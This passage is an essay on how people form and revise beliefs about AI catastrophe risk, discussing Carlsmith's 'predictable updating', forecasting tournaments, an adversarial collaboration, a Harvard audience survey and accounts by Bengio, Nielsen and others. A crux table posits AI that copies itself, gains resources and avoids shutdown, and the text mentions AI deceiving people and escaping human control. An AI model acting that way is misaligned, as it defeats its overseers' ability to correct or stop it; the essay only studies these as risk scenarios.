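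The reader has a point. A burden of proof can determine what a government should do when nobody has made a good enough case, but not what the teacher should believe. If a prosecutor fails to prove a man guilty, the court should release him, but the jurors needn't think he is innocent. It is also unclear why only people who want restrictions should carry the burden, since a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on everyone else.

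### What the opponents agree on

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe their position and *AI 2027*'s as rival worldviews, each with its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence. They say that if they are wrong, they will probably be "wrong wholesale". *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, written from the other side, likewise calls its biggest disagreement with them "paradigmatic".

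But the two sides share more than Lynch's account of deep disagreement would suggest. In November 2025 they published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody had solved the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, that AIs should not control critical systems, and that developers should be open about their safety measures. They also discussed "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed if anyone developed and deployed it within a decade. Three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for its development, so a long delay would count against their view.

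Both sides expected that AIs would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. Williams reports that in 2026 an AI system produced a computer-checked solution to one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems, so both were too cautious, at least about mathematics. He also cites an assessment by the research organisation METR that Anthropic's models had been improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, probably mostly because of AI itself. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happened. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan still defended their framework "unless and until" there was such a discontinuity.

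They can reasonably reply that better models don't change hospitals or courts overnight. In their guide, they say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their view, because it concerns how slowly AI affects society. That makes the view hard to test with laboratory results, but people can still test it by measuring how fast businesses and governments adopt AI. Both sides were planning to develop measures to help distinguish their two futures.

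Past forecasts also help a little. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, published a scenario in 2021 that described AI's technical progress well, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that he was mostly wrong about its social effects, as he conceded. The claim that AI poses an existential risk depends on predictions about both technical progress and social effects.

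### Where a leap might be needed

The requests about attention and credence seem easier to assess than the other two. The best argument against this division is that the teacher can't choose a credence until she has decided what counts as evidence. She may end up near 0.25 if she trusts theoretical arguments and near 0.001 if she doesn't.

She can avoid choosing by giving some weight to both. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the concerned group's way of reasoning is the better guide:

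0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.026

That is well above the 0.002 at which the cheap precaution became worthwhile. Her credence would fall below that threshold only if she gave the concerned group's reasoning a weight of less than about 0.4 per cent. She still isn't neutral, because the weight reflects her own standards, and anyone could make the same argument for a made-up prophecy. But she has some reason, such as the group's forecasts of AI progress, to give its reasoning more weight than a prophet's. So she can reach a credence high enough to justify the precaution without first adopting either worldview.

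Accepting theoretical arguments also does not always require a leap. Most people already accept some, such as an engineer's argument that a proposed bridge would collapse. The teacher could ask how often arguments with as many untested steps as the case for AI risk have turned out to be right. She would need a leap only if she went from giving such arguments almost no weight to treating them as decisive, or the reverse, without learning anything about their reliability.

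Reorganising her life raises Paul's original problem, because she may not know what it would be like to leave teaching and work on AI risk, or what she would come to care about. The change could also affect her standards. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the AI safety community as an echo chamber where a high risk estimate can signal commitment. She could volunteer for a summer first and keep in touch with her brother.

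The opposite change could be just as hard for someone who has worked on AI risk for ten years. If he dismissed the risk, he might lose his job, his friends and his sense of purpose. For the teacher, living as if there were no risk mostly means carrying on as before. But she can do that without dismissing the risk, if she thinks she can do little about it.

### The comparison with religion

Critics often compare belief in AI risk to religion. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, finds religiosity throughout speculation about AI, including in hopes of a "technological singularity", which some mock as "the rapture of the geeks". O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, writes about technology "prophets" who present a God-like superintelligence as inevitable. M. F. Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, recalls Archbishop Wulfstan of York, who told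 the English in 1014 that the world was nearing its end.

The comparison does fit some social features of the movement, such as a close community and a story about the end of the world. These could lead people to believe in the risk whether or not it was real, so agreement among members is weaker evidence than it seems. But Nielsen thinks that many people who dismiss the risk are also siding with a group, one that looks optimistic and successful, and that people on both sides often follow their "tribe" because the evidence is weak.

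None of this settles whether the risk is real. The long history of failed prophecies is a reason to start with a low credence, but the teacher should still change it if she finds good evidence. Wulfstan was wrong about the end of the world, but a Viking army had burned Oxford a few years earlier and the king had fled to Normandy. Whatever people thought of his sermon, they needed evidence such as the number of Viking ships to judge how dangerous the Vikings were.

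## Whether views on AI risk change by updating or by a leap

Suppose the teacher puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent, and two years later at 50 per cent. She may have updated, meaning that she learned something and judged it by the standards she already had. In that case, what she learned must have been 99 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, because her odds were 1 to 99 and are now even. Or she may have made a leap, in which her standards changed as well.

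If people change their views on AI risk by updating, their views should shift a lot when something surprises them and very little otherwise. They should be able to say in advance what would change their minds, and people who disagree should often name the same events. If people leap, their views should hardly shift while others argue with them, and then many connected beliefs should change at about the same time, including beliefs about how fast technology spreads, whom to trust and how much a theoretical argument is worth.

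Updating and leaping can look alike from outside. Someone who updates won't change her view when she hears an argument for the tenth time, but she can change it greatly in a minute, as a patient does when she opens a test result. So neither stubbornness nor speed shows much about which has happened. It matters more whether the size of the change fits the evidence, and nobody can judge that without knowing what the person expected beforehand.

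### Being alarmed by something you expected

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that when a company releases a better AI model and people try it, many who weren't worried about AI become worried. That makes sense if the model surprised them. But Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, and when he tried the new ones in 2023, part of him still reacted as if their progress were news.

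He calls that part his gut and contrasts it with his head, which holds his considered probabilities. He first heard about AI risk in 2013 and laughed. Later he found the argument strong but couldn't picture what it described. When he asked someone at the research institute where he worked how to imagine an AI killing everybody, the answer was "whirling knives". For years he took his gut's calm as a sign that his head might be wrong. He now gives it less weight, because gut feelings are a poor guide to distant things. For example, young men going to war may sincerely say they expect to see friends die and still be unprepared for it.

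The essay includes a worked example about GPT-6, which was then a long way off. Suppose you are 80 per cent confident that it will be "scary smart". If it is, your credence in catastrophe will be 50 per cent, and if it isn't, 10 per cent. Your credence today should then be:

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42

But from a distance you might guess that a scary smart GPT-6 would take you only to 20 per cent. In that case you would now say:

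0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18

When the model arrives, your gut wakes up and you go to 50 per cent after all. You had thought such a model likely, and you had already said what it would do to your credence, so the extra 30 points don't come from anything you failed to foresee about the model. A bookmaker could exploit you as well. Today you would agree to sell him, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if there is a catastrophe, with the sale to take place only if GPT-6 is scary smart. You expect the ticket to be worth $20 to you by then, but it will be worth $50. (Collecting the winnings might be difficult.)

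Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the probability that the relevant AI systems would exist by then at 65 per cent. These figures imply a risk of 0.05 ÷ 0.65, or about 8 per cent, if the systems were built. He realised that facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion would frighten him much more than an 8 per cent risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

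All this assumes that the later fear deserves some trust. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that she will think a crash more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate while she is still at home. Elga and Briggs restricted the reflection principle for the same kind of reason. Carlsmith says that whether to trust the later fear is a judgement call, but he tends to trust his future self, who will have more data. He would also defer to that self if it turned out to be less afraid.

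He compares a journalist who has the right casualty figures with a soldier who knows what a casualty is. The comparison doesn't quite help him. The soldier understands better how bad each death is, much as Mary understands red better once she has seen it, but the journalist still knows better how many people died. If meeting a powerful AI teaches you how terrible a catastrophe would be, you have more reason to try to prevent one, but no reason yet to think it more probable. Your alarm should raise your credence only if it responds to something that makes a catastrophe more likely, such as the AI's ability to deceive, which you had never properly thought through.

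### A limit on how worried you can expect to become

For people who update properly, there is a limit on how likely they can think it that they will become much more worried. Someone who updates by conditionalisation, and expects to learn only true things, must expect her later credence to equal her present credence, *p*, on average. Let *q* be the probability she gives to reaching some higher credence, *c*. In those cases her later credence is at least *c*, and in all other cases it is at least 0. So:

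*p* ≥ *q* × *c* + (1 − *q*) × 0

and therefore *q* ≤ *p*/*c*.

The same limit covers reaching *c* at any time, not just on a chosen date. If she stopped updating on the first day she reached *c*, her average later credence would still be *p*, so the calculation wouldn't change.

With a credence of 1 per cent, the teacher can give at most a 2 per cent chance to ever reaching 50 per cent, and at most a 10 per cent chance to reaching 10 per cent. These limits assume that her credence would otherwise drop to zero. If good news could only halve it to 0.5 per cent, her chance of reaching 50 per cent would have to be about 1 per cent. The sceptic who thought of joining the religious community had a credence of 0.1, so she could have given at most an 11 per cent chance to reaching 0.9. She gave it 62 per cent because she didn't expect the year to change her mind by conditionalisation.

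The lower a person's credence is, the less likely they should think it is to ever rise to a given higher level. Carlsmith mentions the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at one in five million, though he also doubted that estimating it made methodological sense. Anyone with that credence should see at most a one in 10,000 chance of ever reaching 0.2 per cent. The limit also applies to pessimists. A person who is 99.99 per cent sure of doom should see at most a 1 per cent chance of ever falling to 99 per cent.

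Some people say they will start worrying about AI risk when a leading scientific journal publishes the argument for it. If someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of that happening, and publication would raise her credence in the risk to 1 per cent, her credence should already be at least 0.1 per cent.

The direction of a change can still be predictable. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your credence in dying is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign to that effect a mile downstream. You will probably see no sign, and your credence in dying will then rise to 10 per cent. Similarly, someone who expects powerful AI but thinks it will probably be harmless should expect to grow slightly more worried as it gets closer, but not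 to go from 8 per cent to 50.

The limit is harder to use as evidence that someone leapt. If the teacher was updating, the jump to 50 per cent had a chance of up to 2 per cent, and events that unlikely do happen. A hundred people making the same jump wouldn't be a hundred separate signs of a leap, because one surprising event could have moved them all.

Carlsmith thinks that evidence should usually move people towards the truth, so someone who doubts the risk should, in many cases, expect to worry less over time. Readers of the essay also objected that half the steps of a random walk lead away from where it ends. Another example was that if the risk were 1 per cent every year until 2050 and zero afterwards, people would rightly worry a little less each year, even if the catastrophe came in the last one. Both examples are sound, but they don't affect the limit, which depends only on the average.

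Another reader applied the limit to people whose worry comes and goes. Going from 20 to 30 per cent can have a probability of at most 2/3. Going back down raises the chance of no catastrophe from 70 to 80 per cent, so it can have a probability of at most 7/8. The probability of ten such round trips is then at most:

(2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.005

Yet many people who think about AI, including Carlsmith, report swings like this. Grace suggested to him that people can keep only part of their evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days. If so, a large change in someone's estimate may come from which evidence she had in mind that day.

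Carlsmith also warns against taking anyone's old numbers too seriously. You might say the probability that the next president will be a potato is one in 10⁵⁰, and a moment later say one in 10⁴⁰. Your credence has apparently risen ten-billionfold, but you never really had the first one. He advises people who once gave AI risk a careless number to say "oops" and correct it. A careless first number may also be the most likely explanation for the teacher's jump. If she had never thought about her 1 per cent, she could reach a very different figure by thinking it through, without learning a new fact or changing her standards.

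### Eight weeks of argument

Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far argument changes the estimates of people who have already thought about them. The first was the 2022 tournament in which AI experts were more worried than superforecasters. According to Hadshar, 169 forecasters took part between June and October. They had incentives to share their best arguments, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that after four months neither group had materially changed the other's views.

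Critics thought the participants hadn't engaged enough, or that nobody had made a good case for worrying. So the institute ran a smaller, more intensive project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

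They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity didn't recover for at least a million years.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. One went from 25 to 20 per cent because the response had exceeded already fairly high expectations. This is what updating should look like, but it was a response to events rather than to the other side's arguments. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered theirs, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

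The participants also looked for "cruxes", events by 2030 that would change their estimates. Together with the researchers, they came up with about 250 ideas, and they made forecasts on the most promising. For each event, they gave its probability and the risk of catastrophe if it happened, and the researchers worked out the risk if it didn't. Each figure below is a separate median, so the rows don't average out exactly.

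| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Respected researchers on AI alignment change their minds | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
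| Progress in technologies that could cause extinction | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |

Whether the first event would happen was among the best questions the two sides found. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate would rise tenfold. But the sceptics thought it very unlikely, and Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to about 21.5 percentage points. Most of the other good questions mattered to one side and hardly at all to the other.

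Each group also expected to learn a lot from whether its own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the reason is more likely to be that people would see a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new information than that they are loyal to their group. If everyone in a group waits for the others, the whole group may be slow to change its view and then change it together, which would look like a leap even if each member was updating sensibly.

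The lack of movement doesn't show that people can change sides only by a leap. The median sceptic, at 0.10 per cent, could give at most a 10 per cent chance to ever reaching 1 per cent, so if people change their views by updating, most in that position should stay below 1 per cent. Such firmness isn't peculiar to AI either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that when scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations were asked whether the work had changed anyone's beliefs, about 34 per cent said it had, 24 per cent said it hadn't and 41 per cent said it was complicated.

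### Why the gap remained

Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the two sides understood each other, since each could list most of the other's main arguments. This doesn't rule out a difference of worldview, since Saul, in Faulkner's example, could have understood the Christians' claims without sharing their worldview.

The sceptics' account of what the concerned group thought also left out the first argument on that group's own list, that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out the omission. The sceptics themselves argued that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, and the concerned group reported this argument accurately. Each side apparently treated the outcome it expected as the default and counted the steps needed to avoid it.

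Despite their different headline figures, the two groups gave similar forecasts for the long run. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90 per cent that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88 per cent. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance to at least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. But the median date by which they expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned group.

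Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, a difference Lohn described.

Some readers doubted that this last difference was part of anyone's worldview. One asked whether the concerned group also trusted long arguments on other subjects, because trusting them only on this one might be special pleading. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to make a long argument, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. A third agreed but said that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason to make them.

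The first reader's question is the most useful, because a change in someone's standards should also affect how she judges arguments about, say, the economy or the climate. Nobody in the project answered questions of that kind, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists this as a topic for future research. Although the researchers deliberately recruited people who disagreed, the most worried sceptic finished at 2 per cent and the least worried concerned participant at 2.4, so the estimates don't suggest two worldviews closed to each other.

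### An evening at Harvard

Most people have never spent 80 hours on the subject, and their views may be easier to change. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

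About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or something similarly bad if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate, taking the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

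| How much they had heard before | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(One more person had heard nothing.) The pattern is roughly what updating predicts, since the arguments were newest to the people who moved most. The changes were also modest. In the group that had heard a little, 60 per cent of people moved and the average rise across the group was 12 points, so those who moved went up by about 20 points on average, which is one step in the middle of the scale. There were only ten self-described experts, two of whom moved, so the fall in the last row could easily be chance.

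Kestin and Soares also found that people became more confident in their answers, and that those whose estimates rose tended to gain more confidence. They take this as further evidence of belief updating, but the evidence is weak because converts such as Stephen Bradley also become more confident.

The speaker was also one of the people who reported these results, and there was no control group to show how much answers drift when people fill in the same survey twice. Audience members may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even though they answered anonymously. They were also less sceptical than AI researchers to begin with. Their median answer beforehand was already in the range from 40 to 60 per cent, whereas AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5 per cent. Without a later survey, nobody knows whether the changes lasted.

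So the event shows that an hour of argument can slightly change the views of interested people, but not what would happen to someone like the teacher's brother, who wouldn't have gone. Research on conspiracy theories offers some hope of changing his mind. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier experiments in which believers talked to an AI that answered their particular reasons with evidence, and their belief fell substantially and stayed lower. The effect didn't depend on their knowing that they were talking to a machine. Many psychologists had thought such views immune to evidence, so we should be wary of concluding that someone needs a conversion just because general arguments have failed. But conspiracy theorists usually rely on checkable factual claims, while the case for or against AI risk relies much more on predictions.

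### After the evidence arrived

Since 2023 everyone has had a lot of evidence about how quickly AI improves. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. It scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026.

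The forecasters in the 2022 tournament made the same kind of error. The superforecasters expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the experts expected it in 2030, but it won in 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up that year found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7 per cent probability to the results AI went on to achieve on standard tests.

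People can miss repeatedly in one direction without refusing to learn. One reader of Carlsmith's essay pointed to financial markets, whose forecasts of interest rates have also seemed to err predictably, and argued that people can make such errors while updating properly on a slowly changing process. Todd's account of his own errors fits this. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also misread how test scores grow. By the end of the year he had corrected both mistakes, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

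Other forecasters made similarly specific corrections. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, withdrew his opinion of a year earlier that language models might be the wrong tool for forecasting, after AI systems took 5 of the top 10 places in a forecasting competition. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, had instead expected too much progress. They found that measurable quantities had advanced at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75, and calculated how much later superintelligence would arrive if that pace continued. None of these people needed a new worldview to identify and change the assumption that had failed.

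But these are forecasts of what AI can do, which turn out right or wrong within a year or two. Todd didn't score estimates of the risk of catastrophe, which the people he scored may have raised, lowered or left unchanged. It also isn't obvious which they should have done. In 2023 the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave a 20 per cent chance to AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and said that if it happened, their estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. The concerned group said it would make them slightly less worried. AI has now solved hundreds of open problems, so a sceptic whose estimate barely moved in 2026 was responding as the sceptics had said they would.

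The teacher's brother could be held to a similar forecast if he had made one. Suppose that in 2024 he gave a 20 per cent chance to AI solving a famous open problem by the end of 2026. He put the risk of catastrophe at 4 per cent if it did and 0.5 per cent if it didn't, so his credence was:

0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.012

If he learned nothing else relevant, he should now be at 4 per cent. If he is still at 1.2 per cent, he has ignored evidence that he said would count. If he is at 60 per cent, the calculation can't explain the increase, and his sister could reasonably ask what else has changed.

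Hardly anyone records in advance how a future event would change their views, but the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration did so for more than 30 possible events. By 2030, it will be known whether most of these events happened. Researchers could then ask the same people for new estimates and compare them with the changes they predicted in 2023. The comparison would be rough, because the participants never gave estimates for several events happening together, but it would still be a better test than asking them years later how they came to change their minds.

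## What people report after changing their minds about AI risk

People who change how they live can seem to have undergone a conversion when only their expectations have changed. Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, recalls that the people who planned for nuclear war at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, famously didn't pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need the money. They presumably wanted a comfortable old age as much as anyone.

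Suppose the schoolteacher thinks a dollar saved for retirement will do her 1.5 times as much good as a dollar spent now, if she lives to spend it. When she put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 per cent, saving the dollar was worth 0.99 × 1.5 ≈ 1.49, so she saved it. At 50 per cent, saving it is worth 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, so she should spend it. Her plans have reversed, but she values her present and her old age as she did before.

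For the change to be transformative in Paul's sense, the teacher would also have to learn something she could learn only through experience, and her core values would have to change. If she could no longer make sense of her old view, the change would start to look like a conversion in Faulkner's strict sense.

### Yoshua Bengio

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, did some of the work that modern AI depends on. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he describes how he changed his mind about AI risk in 2023. Four years earlier, he had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which argues that people could lose control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument but "had not fully digested" what it meant emotionally for him and his career. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries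 away and would bring people large benefits long before then. He was glad that somebody was studying AI safety, and continued his own research.

When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two he was more impressed by how well it handled language and how often it at least appeared to reason. GPT-4 was better still at deliberate reasoning, although some of his own papers had argued that such systems lacked ingredients needed for it. As far as he could tell, the improvement had come from more computing power and more or better data, not from new principles. He was now 90 per cent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years.

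This looks like updating. Suppose he had earlier given a 5 per cent chance to human-level AI within 20 years, and a 20 per cent chance to catastrophe if it arrived. The risk over those 20 years would have been:

0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01

If the first figure rises to 0.9 and the second stays the same, the risk is 0.18. These invented numbers show how Russell's argument could come to matter far more to someone who trusted it no more than before. Bengio also read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, so his second figure may have risen too.

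Bengio may also have learned something from his experience of ChatGPT. TIME reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to it and needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. But a colleague who had only read GPT-4's test results could have shortened their own forecast in the same way, so the experience seems to explain Bengio's alarm better than his new estimate.

Bengio also found the change difficult. People want to think of themselves as good and their work as worthwhile, he writes, so it hurts to suspect they have helped build something destructive. They brush the thought aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. He had built his identity around doing useful science, and on some days he wished he could stop thinking about the danger. He often thought of his grandchild, who was then 20 months old.

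These obstacles could explain why Bengio took so long to worry, but they don't show that he was right to worry. Someone who has publicly warned of a catastrophe also has a self-image to protect, because he would be embarrassed to have frightened people for nothing. Bengio accepts that biases probably still affect his thinking.

Bengio's values seem to have changed less than his work. He asked whether his research served the values he already had and decided it might not. In 2023 he planned to move towards research on AI safety, and in 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit, to do it. He can still explain why his old view seemed reasonable, though he now calls it short-sighted. If a scientist's sense of who he is counts as a core value, Bengio may have gone through part of a personal transformation, but he did so slowly and could follow the reasons for it.

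Bengio also tries to explain why capable colleagues who share his humanist values disagree with him so strongly. He compares them to statistical models that fit the same data equally well but give very different answers about cases far from that data. Machines more intelligent than people are such a case, because nobody has dealt with them before. He thinks AI researchers, who are used to controlled experiments, have to reason more like social scientists on this question. This is the closest he comes to recommending a change of epistemic standards, though he is asking his colleagues to adopt standards that other scholars already use.

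He adds that caution can mean different things in research and in making decisions. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear chain reaction, and considered it conservative to play the possibility down. Leo Szilard considered it conservative to assume that it would happen and take precautions. The two could have agreed on the 10 per cent and still disagreed about what to do. Some of Bengio's colleagues may disagree with him in this way, but those who think the risk is close to zero do not.

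### Geoffrey Hinton and Michael Nielsen

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio's mentor, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Bengio told TIME that they had reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". Their agreement is better evidence than if one had persuaded the other, but they had seen the same models and had trained in the same tradition. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, had much the same evidence in 2023 but wasn't alarmed.

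According to Bengio, Hinton made an argument about hardware in a talk that May. People share knowledge slowly, at about 39 bits per second in speech, whereas digital systems can copy what they have learned to one another many orders of magnitude faster. A machine that worked on the same principles as human intelligence would therefore automatically surpass it. People can assess whether this argument is right without having a new kind of experience.

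Nielsen (2024) describes a personal crisis that began before ChatGPT existed in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*. Much of his work from 2011 to 2015 was on AI, and later in that decade he began to doubt that this work was wise. He considered changing careers, becoming an activist against AI, and taking his book about neural networks offline, but these steps seemed short-sighted to him. His unease then spread to all his technical projects. He had devoted his life to science and now wondered whether that had been "a grave mistake".

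His doubts went deeper than Bengio's, because he questioned the pursuit of science itself and not only the direction of his research. But he did so because science might get everyone killed, which he had presumably always opposed. He also kept looking for a way to remain optimistic about science, so he doesn't seem to have stopped valuing it.

Nielsen's explanation of disagreement gives more support to the idea of a leap. He thinks experts acquire "bundles of intuition" over thousands of hours of training. Physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much power is hidden in matter, so they find it easier to believe that someone will discover a cheap and simple way to cause a catastrophe. Economists have less of this feeling and a better sense of scarcity. Nielsen doesn't argue for his own view in detail, because he would have to convey "an entire culture".

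The religious community said something similar when it told the sceptic that she had to live there to see the evidence. But Nielsen thinks it is reasonable to demand a detailed argument. When Szilard and Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they told him which materials could be split and how this would lead to an explosion, rather than telling him to become a physicist. Relevant training doesn't guarantee the right intuition either. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, declared as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off.

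Nielsen gives two reasons not to expect a complete account of the danger. Publishing one could give people a recipe for extinction, and any path to catastrophe that a person can describe doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. Neither reason is evidence that the danger is real.

### When feelings catch up

The teacher's credence could also stay the same while her feelings about it changed. A student described this on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do good effectively, in response to Carlsmith's essay on gut feelings. He had already accepted the case for AI risk intellectually, but then he began to feel that it was true and, at about the same time, that he would one day die. He became depressed, postponed exams, worked much less, and cared less about helping others and more about his own survival. He also examined his beliefs about AI more closely and thought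 he understood the subject somewhat better, but he didn't think this made up for the harm.

The student's case fits Paul's description better than Bengio's does. He seems to have learned what it is like to feel that a catastrophe is coming, which no argument had taught him, and his motives changed even though he hadn't learned that the risk was higher. But depression can stop people from acting on their values without changing those values. He still judged the change by how much good he was doing for everyone, which suggests that he hadn't given up his old ideals. He also warned that his experience might not be typical, since he had a history of obsessive rumination and was having other difficulties at the time.

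A contributor to the forum discussion *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* reports coming to expect advanced AI about 20 years sooner over a few months, and compares the experience to "receiving a terminal diagnosis". Counselling and antidepressants helped. The contributor moved into a career in AI and now donates only to reducing existential risks, but also gives more parties and still saves for retirement. Much of this is what someone might do after a real diagnosis, and people who give more parties because they expect to have less time left usually cared about their friends already.

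Moods can also affect what people say they believe. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, the economics writer Noah Smith says he is much more worried about a catastrophe than he was three years earlier. He also admits that he once gave a gloomy picture of humanity's future because he was in a bad mood. Few people mention their mood when they explain a change of mind, and after a few years they may not remember it.

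### People who became less worried

Some people have moved the other way. Beth, who works in mathematics and computer science, used to think that AI safety would be a good career for her. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, she traces most of her belief to faulty thinking, including being misled by language. If she called a car "self-driving", she imagined something like a cab driver with good intentions, whereas "pre-driven" reminded her that programmers had written rules for it. When she reworded arguments for AI risk this way, none of them convinced her anymore.

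The second bias was a wish for significance. Her work was already interesting, well paid and respected, and saving the universe would have given her life cosmic importance too. The third was a habit of writing probabilities as percentages. People readily use numbers as large as 10⁵⁰ to describe the stakes, but a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ looks absurd as a percentage because it needs so many zeros. She suspected that the chance that AI safety work would be effective might be even lower, though she called her argument for this very rough.

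Beth learned mainly about herself. If a wish to be important had made her too confident, she was right to lower her credence to what the remaining evidence supported. But that wish has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, just as a doctor's desire to be a hero has no bearing on whether the patient is ill. Her test of language is more useful, because she can use it to spot arguments that depend on imagining a person inside the machine. It can't show that a system is harmless, since a "fitted model" that breaks into a company's computers does the same damage whatever it is called.

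Young (2025), in *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, reports lowering his estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from about 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. His odds went from 1:19 to 1:99, so his new evidence should be about five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. He lists his considerations and marks whether each raises or lowers the risk. Among those that lower it, the public was starting to dislike AI, and revenue was spreading among many companies, which he thought made them easier for governments to control. Among those that raise it, conflict between the United States and China might lead to a race.

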